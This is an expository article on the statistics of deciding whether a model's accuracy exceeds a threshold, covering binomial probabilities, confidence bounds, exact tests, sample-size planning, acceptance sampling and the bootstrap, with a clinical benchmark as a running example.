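# Stating the probability that a model's accuracy exceeds a threshold

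## What it means to say that accuracy exceeds a threshold

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems often need to know whether a model reaches some threshold of performance, such as answering at least 80% of questions correctly on a test of one skill. The threshold may mark the point at which a model is good enough to use in a product, or capable enough to worry about in a safety evaluation. The usual procedure is to run the finished model on a limited number of questions and compare the share it answers correctly with the threshold. Interpreting the result is harder, because a different batch of similar questions would have given a somewhat different score, and because "the probability that accuracy exceeds 80%" can refer to several quantities with different values.

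*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the state subsidises and what a doctor may bill. Before the first run, Epstein set a threshold of 90% for the leading model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro scored highest, with 127 out of 137 correct (92.7%). This score is above 90%, but the result is inconclusive under Epstein's decision rule because the 95% confidence interval, 87.1% to 96.0%, includes the threshold. Epstein later raised the threshold to 95%, which is also inside the interval.

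A *fixed model* is one whose weights and settings do not change during the test. An *item* is one question or task, and a grader marks each answer right or wrong. The *test-set size*, n, is the number of items on which the model receives a score, which can be smaller than the number written. Epstein wrote 142 items, set aside five on which the guidelines give no directive, and dropped calls that failed or returned unreadable output, so n was 137 for most models and 136 or 135 for the rest. *Observed accuracy* is the share of the n items that the model got right. The *threshold*, t, is the accuracy that the evaluator picks in advance for comparison.

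*True accuracy*, p, is the share the model would get right in the long run, over the whole population of items or runs that the claim is about. Nobody observes p directly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions, so p is the model's average score over that population. Anyone making a claim about p has to say which population they mean. Epstein's population is the set of precise, checkable Australian rules that Epstein would write questions about, which is much narrower than clinical practice. One can also limit the claim to the items in the test. NIST, the US standards agency, calls accuracy on those items "benchmark accuracy" in its *New Report* and distinguishes it from "generalized accuracy".

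Fixing the model removes the variation that comes from retraining. *Error bars*, machine-learning course notes from the University of Edinburgh, warns that a standard error computed on a test set indicates how far one trained model's future performance might stray from the estimate, but not how performance might change if someone trained the model again. The spread of scores across several trained models shows that variation, and published error bars do not always make clear whether they show this spread or the standard error.

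### The binomial model

Suppose the model has the same probability p of getting each item right, and success on one item has no bearing on success on another. The number of correct answers, X, then follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(X = k) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The factor $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$ is the probability of one particular pattern of k right answers and n − k wrong ones. The binomial coefficient is the number of such patterns. The chance that observed accuracy reaches the threshold is the product of the two, summed over every k from tn (rounded up to a whole number) to n.

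Suppose a model answers 85 of 100 items correctly and the threshold is 80%. If its true accuracy p is 85%, the binomial formula gives a probability of only about 0.11 for a score of exactly 85, and nearby scores are almost as likely. The standard deviation of observed accuracy around p is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or 3.6 percentage points here. The model's five-point lead over the threshold is therefore about 1.4 standard deviations.

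The formula assumes that items are independent and share a common success rate, and both assumptions can fail. Independence fails when items are related, such as several questions about one passage of text. On one reading-comprehension test, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. The assumption of a common success rate can hold even when some questions are harder than others. If someone draws items at random from a large population and runs the model once on each, then before the draw every item has the same chance of being answered correctly, which is the average over the population, and the number of correct answers is exactly binomial.

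The binomial formula can overstate how much a score varies when a model is rerun on the same items. If a model always gets the same 85 of 100 questions right and the other 15 wrong, it scores 85 on every run, but the formula predicts a standard deviation of 3.6 points. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites a measured case from coding tests in which the model attempted each problem many times. An interval that pooled all the attempts as one binomial sample was about twice as wide as it should have been if p meant accuracy on that fixed set of problems, and about half as wide as it should have been if p meant accuracy on new problems.

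### Three probabilities behind one phrase

The model from earlier got 85 out of 100 right. If asked for the probability that its accuracy exceeds 80%, three statisticians could answer 0.93, 0.88 and 0.83 without any of them having made a mistake.

The figure of 0.93 is a *clearing probability*, the chance that observed accuracy on n items reaches the threshold t if true accuracy is p. It is written P(observed ≥ t | p, n), where the bar means "given", and it treats p as known and the score as uncertain. A model with a true accuracy of 85% will answer at least 80 of 100 items correctly about 93% of the time. This is the right quantity for planning a test, when there is no score yet and the evaluator wants to know whether a model of a given quality would reach the threshold. It describes a result poorly, because the calculation assumes a true accuracy of 85%, and the only ground for that is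 that the model scored 85%. A model with a true accuracy of 82% could easily have scored the same, and its clearing probability is about 0.75.

The figure of 0.88 is a *posterior probability*, P(p > t | data). Here the score is known and the true accuracy is uncertain. Most readers of a capability report probably have this quantity in mind. Computing it requires both the 100 answers and a *prior*, a distribution describing how plausible each value of p was before the test. The 0.88 assumes a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. Medical statisticians use the same quantity in small drug trials that have no control group. *Bayesian Sequential Monitoring of Single-Arm Trials* (Sambucini, 2021) gives the formula for the probability that a drug's response rate exceeds a fixed target, where patients who respond correspond to items answered correctly.

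The figure of 0.83 is a *predictive probability*, the chance that the same model would reach 80% on a new test of 100 items, given the first result and the same uniform prior. This is the relevant figure for a regulator who plans to repeat a developer's test with new questions. *Interpreting a Bayesian phase II futility clinical trial* describes how to calculate such a probability for a future drug trial, and the same method applies here. It calculates the probability of reaching 80% on the new test for each possible value of p, then averages these probabilities, weighted by the posterior for p.

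That recipe also explains the order of the three numbers. The predictive probability is lower than 0.93 because it allows for the possibility that the model's true accuracy is below the 85% it scored. It is lower than 0.88 because a model whose true accuracy is above the threshold can still score below it on a second test by chance. This is less likely on a longer test, so the predictive probability is about 0.87 with 1,000 new items and approaches 0.88 as the number of items grows.

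The predictive probability that Sambucini discusses in the medical literature can mislead here, because it is the chance that a trial now under way will end in success, and the patients already treated count towards the result. The equivalent for an AI test would be to add items to the same 100 and score them all together. A new test is scored only on its own items, so the two predictive probabilities generally differ even when the data and the prior are the same.

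### Why a confidence level is none of these

Evaluation reports give a confidence interval more often than any of the three probabilities, and readers routinely mistake its "95%" for the posterior probability. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated tests, produces intervals containing the true value at least 95% of the time. That share is the procedure's *coverage*. The 95% describes how often the procedure succeeds, not how likely a particular interval is to contain the true value.

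In the running example, the analyst sets the confidence level at 95% before the model answers any questions, and it stays there whatever the score. The posterior probability that true accuracy exceeds 80% does depend on the score. Under the uniform prior, it is about 0.46 if the model gets 80 right, 0.88 if it gets 85 right, and above 0.999 if it gets 95 right. Because the confidence level does not change with the data, it can hardly measure what the data imply about the threshold. Its definition also does not refer to any threshold or future test.

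*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) traces the misreading of a confidence level as the probability that a computed interval contains the true value to a confusion between what one knows before and after seeing the data. The paper illustrates this with a deliberately silly procedure that takes two measurements and reports an interval containing every possible number if the first is larger than the second, and an empty interval otherwise. The interval contains the true value exactly half the time, so this is a valid 50% confidence procedure. But nobody who has seen the result would call it 50% likely to be right, since the infinite interval certainly contains the true value and the empty one certainly does not. Jerzy Neyman, who invented confidence intervals in the 1930s, wrote that the answer "is obviously in the negative" when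 he asked whether the stated percentage is the probability that the true value lies in an interval already computed.

More recent treatments agree on the definition. *Confidence as Forecast* (2026) describes coverage as a design-stage property of the procedure and the data distribution that does not depend on any one dataset. Once the data are in, the interval either covers the true value (1) or misses it (0), and the average of these outcomes over all the datasets that might have arisen is 95%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, adds that one can construct an interval with a 95% probability of containing the true value, but this requires a prior in addition to every assumption the confidence interval needs.

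The misreading is close to universal, including among people with training. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to professional statisticians. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a confidence interval, all of them false. About 2% spotted all six, and experience made no difference. (Other researchers have criticised that questionnaire's design, so the 2% may be harsh, but studies with different questions also found high error rates.)

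The review also covers a belief that matters for anyone who plans to repeat a test. Many researchers think that about 95% of repeat results will fall inside the first 95% interval. The true figure is about 83%. The repeat result carries sampling error of its own, so the gap between two results is typically √2 times as large as the error in either one, and a margin of 1.96 standard errors is worth only 1.39. (That this resembles the predictive probability of 0.83 in the running example is a coincidence. One concerns landing inside an interval, the other landing above a line.)

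### What a larger test changes, and what it does not

A longer test makes a score less noisy. The table gives the probability that a model scores at least 80%, for four test sizes and three true accuracies.

| Items (n) | Correct answers needed | True accuracy 75% | True accuracy 80% | True accuracy 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| 500 | 400 | 0.005 | 0.53 | 0.999 |
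| 1,000 | 800 | 0.0001 | 0.52 | above 0.999 |

A 20-item test is an unreliable way to check whether a model meets an 80% accuracy threshold. It passes a model with 75% accuracy about four times in ten and fails a model with 85% accuracy about one time in six. With 500 items, both errors almost disappear.

The middle column behaves differently. A model whose true accuracy sits exactly on the threshold passes 63% of the time with 20 items and 52% of the time with 1,000, and the figure goes on creeping towards one half without ever leaving its neighbourhood. Doerr (2017), in *An Elementary Analysis of the Probability That a Binomial Random Variable Exceeds*, supplies the pieces of the explanation. When the expected number of correct answers, np, is a whole number, it is also the median, so the chance of reaching it is above one half and the chance of beating it is below one half. The two differ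 only by the chance of hitting it exactly. Doerr shows that this chance is smaller than

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{n}{k(n-k)}}, \qquad k = np,$$

which at p = 80% comes to 0.10 for 100 items and 0.03 for 1,000. The two chances get squeezed together, with one half between them.

Doerr also explains why the numbers rise from left to right in every row. Suppose we draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each of the n items, and count an item as correct when its number is below p. If we raise p and keep the same random numbers, every correct item stays correct and others may become correct, so the chance of reaching any given score can only go up.

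The same behaviour occurs in manufacturing. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, studied an index of how comfortably a production process stays within its specification limits. Manufacturers commonly approve a process when the index, estimated from perhaps 20 to 50 measured parts, reaches 1.33. Jiang and Yang proved that if the true index is exactly 1.33, the chance of approval tends to one half as the sample size $n$ grows. Close to the threshold, the chance of approval depends on how many standard errors separate the true index from 1.33, and the standard error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Their theorem assumes normally distributed measurements, so it does not cover a count of right answers, but the mechanism is the same because both estimates scatter almost symmetrically around the true value once $n$ is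 large.

On a 100-item test with a threshold of 80%, a model whose true accuracy is within about 5 points of the threshold has a probability between roughly 0.1 and 0.9 of scoring above it. On a 1,000-item test, the same holds for a model within about 1.6 points. Using ten times as many items makes this range of true accuracies about a third as wide, but no finite number of items reduces it to zero.

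A model's true accuracy may never be exactly 80%, as in the middle column, but it can be close enough that the verdict could easily change if the model were tested again. Jiang and Yang took 880 dimensions of real manufactured parts, each measured 32 times, and resampled the measurements to see how often the verdict would change. For most dimensions it almost never did, but for about 8% it changed in more than a fifth of the resamples. Model scores can be even more concentrated near a threshold. If Epstein had used a threshold of 80%, 12 of the 28 models would have had a confidence interval that included it.

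In a follow-up, *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing*, Jiang and Yang (2026) propose to stop approving processes solely by comparing capability with the threshold. They would estimate the probability, given the data, that true capability falls short of the threshold, and approve a process only when that probability is small enough. The estimate is close to a posterior probability. For a borderline process it is near one half, so the engineer can see uncertainty that the old rule's pass or fail result would have hidden.

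### Ties and rounding

On a small test, "at least 80%" and "more than 80%" are noticeably different standards. With 20 items, "at least" requires 16 correct answers and "more than" requires 17. A model with a true accuracy of 80% meets the first standard with probability 0.63 and the second with probability 0.41. For a model with a true accuracy of 85%, the probabilities are 0.83 and 0.65. With 1,000 items, the probabilities for the 80% model are much closer, at 0.52 and 0.49. The distinction matters only for observed scores. It makes no difference to a claim about true accuracy under a smooth prior, such as the uniform one, because the posterior probability that true accuracy is exactly 80% is zero.

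Most test sizes do not allow a score of exactly 80%. In Epstein's benchmark, 80% of 135 items is 108, which a model can score. But 80% of 136 items is 108.8 and 80% of 137 is 109.6, so a model has to get 109 or 110 right, which is slightly more than 80%. The effect is bigger and more erratic on tiny tests. A 14-item test and a 15-item test both require 12 correct answers to reach 80%, and the extra item raises the probability that a model with 80% accuracy will reach the threshold from 0.45 to 0.65.

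Rounding can also change whether a result reaches a threshold. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got 109 of Epstein's 137 items right, or 79.6%, which reaches 80% only if it is rounded. Engineers have a standard for such cases. ASTM, the standards body, holds in its practice E29 that a bare numerical limit has no definite operational meaning until someone specifies how many digits of the result count. Under the practice's absolute method, one compares the unrounded result with the limit, and 79.6% fails. Under its rounding method, one first rounds the result to the precision of the limit, so 79.6% becomes 80% and passes. Fortini (2023), who chairs ASTM's committee on quality and statistics, points out that the rounding method in effect extends the limit by half a rounding step, and that neither method is correct by default. The specification therefore has to state which method applies.

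For a model test, rounding to whole percentages turns a threshold of 80% into one of 79.5%. On 100 items this changes nothing, because every score is already a whole percentage. On 1,000 items a score of 795 now passes, and the chance that a model with 80% accuracy passes rises from 0.52 to 0.67. Writing the threshold as 80.0%, which Fortini also suggests, reduces this slack from 0.5 to 0.05 percentage points. Giving the count, 109 out of 137, leaves only the question of which method applies.

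A single item can still decide the outcome under any of these conventions, which is why Epstein looks at the whole interval and not the score alone. *KinyaMed* (2026), a paper on specifying data for a medical classifier, likewise counts a threshold as met only when the lower end of the confidence interval clears it, so a score exactly on the threshold never passes. To avoid relying on a lucky test size like the 15 above, it also requires the chance of passing to stay high enough at the chosen n and at each of the next nine sizes. The paper calculates that under this stricter rule, a model with a true accuracy of 86% needs a test of 710 items to have an 80% chance of passing a threshold of 82%. Simply comparing the score with the threshold would pass that model more than 99% of the time on the same test, but it would also pass a model with a true accuracy of exactly 82% about half the time.

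## Confidence bounds and one-sided tests

A rule that passes a borderline model half the time is of little use to a regulator if wrong passes are harmful. The classical remedy is to set the pass mark far enough above the threshold that a model below the threshold would rarely reach it. Before the test, the evaluator picks a tolerable rate of wrong passes, usually 5%, and calculates the pass mark from the binomial formula.

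Confidence bounds and one-sided tests don't require anyone to agree on a prior. A developer who is sure of its model and a regulator who suspects that the developer tuned it to the test would start from different priors, and after 100 test items they could still hold quite different posterior probabilities. They can agree on the error rate because it is a property of the rule, not of the data, and it holds whatever the true accuracy is. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) states the guarantee for AI agents. If the runs are independent and come from one distribution, an exact lower confidence bound lies at or below the true reliability with at least the stated probability, for every number of runs and every true reliability. The paper limits this guarantee to the tasks, model version and set-up of the test, so it lapses when the developer upgrades the model.

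### The standard error and z

The quickest version uses the standard error. The formula for the spread of a score contains the true accuracy, which nobody knows, so the analyst puts the observed accuracy p̂ in its place:

$$SE = \sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)/n}$$

For 85 right out of 100, this again gives 3.6 percentage points. Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses under every score, and justifies it for large tests by the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores is roughly normally distributed (bell-shaped) even when the individual scores are not. A 95% interval is then the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 78% to 92% here. Miller sees no need for computer resampling unless the statistic or the way the questions are sampled is complicated. This standard error formula applies only to items marked right or wrong. With partial credit,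 the standard error must be calculated from the spread of the individual scores. Miller points out that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the right-or-wrong formula throughout, which tends to make the error bars on partial-credit tests too wide.

To compare the score with a threshold, divide the lead by the standard error:

$$z = \frac{\hat p - t}{SE} = \frac{0.85-0.80}{0.0357} = 1.40$$

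About 92% of a normal curve lies below 1.40, but with 100 items, 92% is a fairly loose approximation of the confidence that accuracy exceeds 80%. It uses the spread of scores for a model with 85% accuracy, whereas the test is based on how often a model with only 80% accuracy would do this well. At 80%, the standard error is 4.0 points, so z falls to 1.25 and the 92% becomes 89%. The normal curve is also smooth and symmetrical, but the number of right answers is always a whole number, and its distribution has a longer tail on the low side when accuracy is high. The binomial formula accounts for both differences and gives 87%. Whether even this 87% is a probability about the model is a separate question, discussed below.

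These differences shrink on larger tests, but they can still change the outcome in a close case. Against a threshold of 80%, a model that gets 820 of 1,000 right has a z of 1.646, just above the 1.645 required for a 5% error rate. By the exact calculation, a model with 80% accuracy has a 6.0% chance of getting 820 or more right, so the same result fails the exact test.

### The exact binomial test

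The exact test drops the normal curve altogether. It begins with two rival hypotheses, H₀: p ≤ t and H₁: p > t. Because H₀ covers every accuracy up to the threshold, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* calls it a one-sided or dividing hypothesis. To test it, one assumes that true accuracy is exactly t and adds up the chances of every score at least as high as the one observed:

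$$p\text{-value} = \sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,t^{k}(1-t)^{n-k}$$

Using t alone covers all of H₀ because a less accurate model is less likely to get a high score. Among the models in H₀, one with accuracy exactly t has the highest chance of passing wrongly, so a rule that limits its chance to 5% also limits the chance for the other models in H₀. *Towards Automated Recommendation of Steady-State Detection Algorithms for Software Performance Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same test for a system that recommends algorithms, with t set to the success rate of a random choice.

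A model with 80% accuracy would get at least 85 out of 100 right with probability 0.13. This is above the 5% error rate, so a score of 85 does not establish that accuracy exceeds 80%. The lowest score that would is 87, where the probability is 0.047; at 86 it is 0.080.

The leading score in Epstein's clinical benchmark is 127 right out of 137. A one-sided test of whether the model's accuracy exceeds 90% gives a p-value of 0.18. The model would have needed 130 right for significance at the 5% level.

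Failing this test is weak evidence that a model is below the threshold. A model with a true accuracy of 85% scores at least 87 out of 100 only about 35% of the time, so it would usually fail. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that a large p-value means only that the data are not unusual under the hypothesis, and that the same data would not be unusual under many others. If a model scores 85 out of 100, the test was too short to show whether its true accuracy is above the threshold.

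### From a test to a lower bound

A p-value applies to only one threshold, so a reader interested in a different threshold would have to repeat the calculation. A *lower confidence bound* covers all thresholds at once. With the score still at 85 out of 100, the exact p-value is 0.011 for t = 75%, which clearly passes the test at the 5% level, and 0.054 for t = 78%, which narrowly fails. The lower confidence bound is 77.8%, the threshold at which the p-value is exactly 0.05. At a 5% error rate, we can conclude that the model's accuracy exceeds any threshold below this bound, but not that it exceeds 80%.

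This is the *Clopper-Pearson bound*, named after the statisticians who published the method in 1934. The bound is valid because it exceeds the true accuracy only if the exact test, applied with the true accuracy as its threshold, gives a p-value below 0.05. By construction, that happens at most 5% of the time.

Software finds the crossing point with a beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1:

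$$L = \mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(0.05;\; x,\; n-x+1)$$

The right-hand side is the 5th percentile of that beta distribution. This can cause confusion because Bayesian analysts use beta distributions as priors. *RubricWorld* (2026) warns that the beta quantile is only a way to compute the bound. Its method for revising the marking instructions that AI graders follow accepts a revision only if a lower bound on the rate of repaired errors is high enough and upper bounds on the rates of new errors are low enough.

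The *Wilson bound*, from 1927, applies the same inversion to the normal approximation. It looks for the accuracy p that lies exactly 1.645 standard errors below the score, with the standard error worked out at p itself:

$$\frac{\hat p - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}} = 1.645$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its smaller root is the bound:

$$L = \frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} - z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.645$$

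For a score of 85 out of 100, the lower bound is 78.2%. The Wald method, which subtracts 1.645 ordinary standard errors from the score, gives 79.1%. Both bounds are below 80%, so the verdict is the same, but the two methods would lead to different verdicts for a score of 86.

| Method | 95% lower bound for 85 out of 100 | Right answers needed to show more than 80% | Chance that a model with 80% accuracy passes |
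|---|---|---|---|
| Wald (standard error at the observed score) | 79.1% | 86 | 8.0% |
| Wilson (standard error at the candidate accuracy) | 78.2% | 87 | 4.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson (exact binomial) | 77.8% | 87 | 4.7% |

The Wald method has a stated error rate of 5%, but its actual error rate in this case is 8%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found its coverage erratic even on fairly large samples, and noted that the skewness of the binomial distribution can harm one-sided intervals more than two-sided ones. They also called Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" unless the user needs guaranteed coverage, because its true error rate can be well below the stated one. For instance, with 20 items and a threshold of 80%, 19 correct answers give a p-value of 0.069, so only a perfect score passes at the 5% level. A model with 80% accuracy gets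 a perfect score just 1.2% of the time, which makes the test much stricter than the evaluator intended.

Which bound to use depends on who would be harmed by a mistake. Wilson is the more sensible default for everyday comparisons, since its error rate is usually close to the stated figure. If someone else will rely on the statement as a certificate, an error rate given as "at most 5%" should never exceed 5%, which favours Clopper-Pearson.

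*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models (2026)* gives an example of such a certificate. Each run gives a model an input containing about 43,700 events, and the run succeeds only if the model reads every event correctly. The certificate is the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bound on the chance that a new run succeeds, with the number of runs and their random seeds fixed in advance. Errors within a run may well be related, so the paper treats the whole run as one item. This makes the sample much smaller, but the design then provides the independence that the binomial formula needs. Fixing the number of runs also matters because the guarantee fails if a team watches the score and stops when it looks good.

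Many reports give only a two-sided interval. The lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is a one-sided 97.5% bound, because the 5% of misses is split between the two ends. Requiring the lower end to exceed the threshold therefore limits wrong passes to roughly 2.5%, rather than the 5% a reader might expect. For 85 correct answers out of 100, the lower end of the two-sided 95% Wilson interval is 76.7%, while the one-sided 95% bound is 78.2%.

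*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents, applies a rule like Epstein's to the two-sided Wilson interval, so a result is inconclusive when the interval includes the threshold. With a threshold of 85% and an observed pass rate of 90%, the interval's lower end is about 79% after 50 runs, 83% after 100 and just over 85% after 200, so the result is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and a pass after 200. Bhardwaj first argues for the error rate from the Wilson interval's coverage, but that coverage can fall below the stated level, and the full proof uses the Clopper-Pearson interval instead.

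### Why 1 minus the p-value is not the probability

The p-value for 85 out of 100 is 0.13, but 1 − 0.13 = 0.87 is not the probability that true accuracy exceeds 80%, because the p-value calculation assumes that accuracy is 80%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* points out that a probability deduced from a set of assumptions cannot also be the probability of those assumptions.

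The misreading persists partly because it often causes little error. The posterior probability under a uniform prior is 0.88, almost the same as one minus the exact p-value. The two are close because one minus the exact p-value is itself a posterior probability, under a prior whose density is proportional to 1/p, where p is the accuracy. That prior puts so much weight on accuracies near zero that its total is infinite, and nobody would choose it to describe a modern language model. After 85 right answers, though, the choice between the two priors hardly matters, since the data rule out the accuracies where they differ most.

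Real prior information can change the probability that a model's accuracy exceeds the threshold by a lot. Suppose the models to be tested have true accuracies of either 78% or 85%. If nine in ten are of the weaker kind, a model that scores 85 out of 100 has a probability of about 0.35 of being above the threshold. If only one in ten is of the weaker kind, the probability is 0.98. The p-value is 0.13 in both cases.

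The same arithmetic limits what can be concluded from a pass. At the pass mark of 87, a model with 78% accuracy passes only 1.6% of the time, well within the 5% limit. But if nine in ten of the models are of that kind, about 29% of the models that pass will be below the threshold. The 5% limit applies to how often weak models pass. A buyer looking at a list of models that passed probably wants to know how many of those are weak, which requires an estimate of how common weak models were to begin with. This is the best argument against relying on error rates alone, and it is stronger when the prior evidence is stronger.

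A p-value also depends on every assumption behind the calculation, including those about how people ran the test and chose what to report, and a prior on accuracy does not fix this. A very small p-value may mean that the model is good, but it may also mean that the test questions were in its training data, or that the developer ran ten versions of the test and published one.

### How many items it takes

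*Power* is the chance that a model whose accuracy is above the threshold passes the test. It is a clearing probability with the stricter pass mark in place of the threshold. On 100 items, the power for a model with 85% accuracy is the 35% mentioned earlier, so if a developer expects 85% accuracy and plans a 100-item test, the model will probably fail it.

The size of test that would do better follows from two requirements on the pass mark c. It must be high enough that a model exactly at the threshold rarely reaches it. In the normal approximation, with α for the tolerated rate of wrong passes, this means

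$$c = t + z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{n}}$$

where $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the point below which a share 1 − α of the normal curve lies (1.645 for α = 5%). It must also be low enough that a model with the hoped-for accuracy p usually reaches it. If β is the tolerated chance of failing such a model, then

$$c = p - z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives

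$$n = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{t(1-t)} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-t}\right)^{2}$$

This is the one-sided formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of its engineering statistics handbook, and the one that SAS's *The POWER Procedure* gives for its statistical software. For a threshold of 80%, a true accuracy of 85%, a 5% error rate and 80% power (so that $z_{1-\beta}$ is 0.842), the calculation runs

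$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.400 + 0.842 \times 0.357}{0.05}\right)^{2} \approx 368$$

The table repeats it for other true accuracies, always with a threshold of 80% and a 5% error rate.

| True accuracy | Items for 80% power | Items for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83 | 109 |
| 85% | 368 | 498 |
| 83% | 1,055 | 1,443 |
| 82% | 2,408 | 3,308 |
| 81% | 9,764 | 13,473 |

Halving the model's lead over the threshold roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, because the lead is squared in the denominator of the sample-size formula. Raising the power from 80% to 90% requires only about a third more runs. In practice, whether a demonstration is affordable depends far more on the lead than on the choice of error rate or method. Bhardwaj puts the price of one complex run of a frontier agent at $5 to $15. At those prices, showing that an agent with 82% accuracy beats 80%, a difference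 many users would never notice, would cost between about $12,000 and $36,000.

The formula gives slightly too few items because it uses a normal approximation. With 368 items, the exact test has a power of about 78%. The NIST handbook includes a correction that adds 1/(p − t) items, which raises the total here to 388 and the exact power to about 82%. In the handbook's example, a manager wants a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the share of defective products from 10% to 20%. This takes 102 items, or 112 with the correction.

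Miller arrives at a similar number of questions for a different problem, comparing two models on the same questions. Under Miller's assumptions, detecting a three-point difference with 80% power takes about 969 questions, and Miller therefore advises that new tests have at least 1,000. Against a fixed threshold of 80%, a test with 1,000 questions can also demonstrate a lead of about three points, but not a lead of two points.

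If good questions are scarce, running the model several times on each can help. Miller considers a case where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because repeats don't reduce the variance that comes from which questions are on the test. Since the required n is proportional to the variance, four answers per question would let an evaluator use half as many questions but would take twice as many runs in total. This is worthwhile only when extra questions are harder to get than extra runs. The analyst must then average the answers to each question and compute the standard error from those averages, and the exact binomial test no longer applies.

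### Acceptance sampling

Manufacturers solved this problem with *acceptance sampling* long before language models existed. A buyer inspects n items from a delivery and accepts the whole delivery if at most c are defective. If wrong answers count as defects, the exact test of 100 items with a pass mark of 87 is the plan n = 100, c = 13.

Engineers describe such a plan by its *operating characteristic curve*, which plots the chance of acceptance against the true share of defects. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* calculates this curve for n = 52 and c = 3. A lot with 1% defects passes 99.8% of the time, one with 5% about 74% of the time, one with 8% about 39% and one with 12% about 11.5%. The curve shows how likely the rule is to accept a lot at each defect rate, which a single p-value does not show. One can draw the same kind of curve for the two model tests discussed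 above, which have nearly the same error rate at the threshold.

| True accuracy | Chance of passing: 100 items, at most 13 wrong | Chance of passing: 388 items, at most 64 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| 80% | 0.047 | 0.046 |
| 82% | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 85% | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 0.88 | above 0.999 |

Both tests protect a regulator about equally well against a model with 80% accuracy. The longer test mainly benefits the developer of a good model, which would fail the shorter test two times in three.

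To design a plan, the two sides choose two points on the curve. One is a quality level that the buyer should nearly always accept, and the chance of rejecting it is the *producer's risk*. The other is a quality level that the buyer should nearly always reject, and the chance of accepting it is the *consumer's risk*. The notation can be confusing because α is the producer's risk in acceptance sampling, but in the threshold test it is the chance of passing a model that should fail, which is the consumer's risk.

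The two conditions have no neat algebraic solution, but *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple search. The search starts by allowing no defects. It finds the maximum sample size that keeps the producer's risk within its limit and the minimum sample size that keeps the consumer's risk within its limit. If the minimum is no larger than the maximum, the search returns the minimum. Otherwise, it allows one more defect and repeats.

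Klie and colleagues applied the method to human-made labels in machine-learning datasets, to decide whether a batch has few enough mistakes to use. They simulated 1,000 inspections of each of two well-known datasets. Their strict plans were designed to accept an error rate of 1% and reject one of 3%. Under these plans, CoNLL 2003, a collection of news sentences with an error rate of 6.4%, was rejected almost every time. Results were inconclusive for the IMDB film reviews, whose error rate of 2.0% lies between the two limits. The same reviews passed most inspections under looser plans, which were designed to accept 2% and reject 5%. The region between the limits is the *indifference zone*, where the designers have agreed in advance to accept either decision. In the 388-item threshold test, this zone runs from 80% to 85%, and a developer whose model's accuracy falls within it is not guaranteed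 to pass.

Accepting or rejecting a batch also took less work than estimating its error rate. For CoNLL 2003 under the strict settings, a single-sample plan required inspecting 585 sentences, compared with 803 to 1,389 for a confidence interval of plus or minus one percentage point. The size of the difference depends on the chosen width, but the reason for it is general. A plan needs only enough sentences to distinguish two error rates, whereas an interval needs enough to be narrow whatever the true rate is.

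The consumer's risk, β, is the chance that the plan accepts a batch whose error rate is at the unacceptable level. It does not give a probability for the batch that the inspector has just accepted. Error rates like β are easy to misread this way, and even this paper does so when it says that an accepted batch has an error rate below the acceptable level "with a chance of β".

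## Bootstrap estimates and repeated subsampling

Exact tests and Clopper-Pearson bounds rest on the binomial formula, which applies only to a count of right and wrong answers. The *bootstrap* works for almost any score. It estimates how much the score would vary by drawing new samples from the answers that the evaluator already has. For a test of n items and a threshold t, it goes like this:

1. List the model's result on each item, 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
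2. Draw n results at random *with replacement*, so that the same item can come up more than once. In a resample of 100, about 37 of the original items don't appear at all.
3. Calculate the accuracy of this resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times and report the share of resamples whose accuracy reaches t.

For the model that got 85 out of 100 right, about 93% of resamples have an accuracy of at least 80%. The middle 95% of resamples run from 78% to 92%, the same interval that the standard error gave. With 10,000 resamples, the 93% figure is accurate to about half a percentage point. More resamples would make that figure more precise but would add no information about the model, since every resample comes from the same 100 answers.

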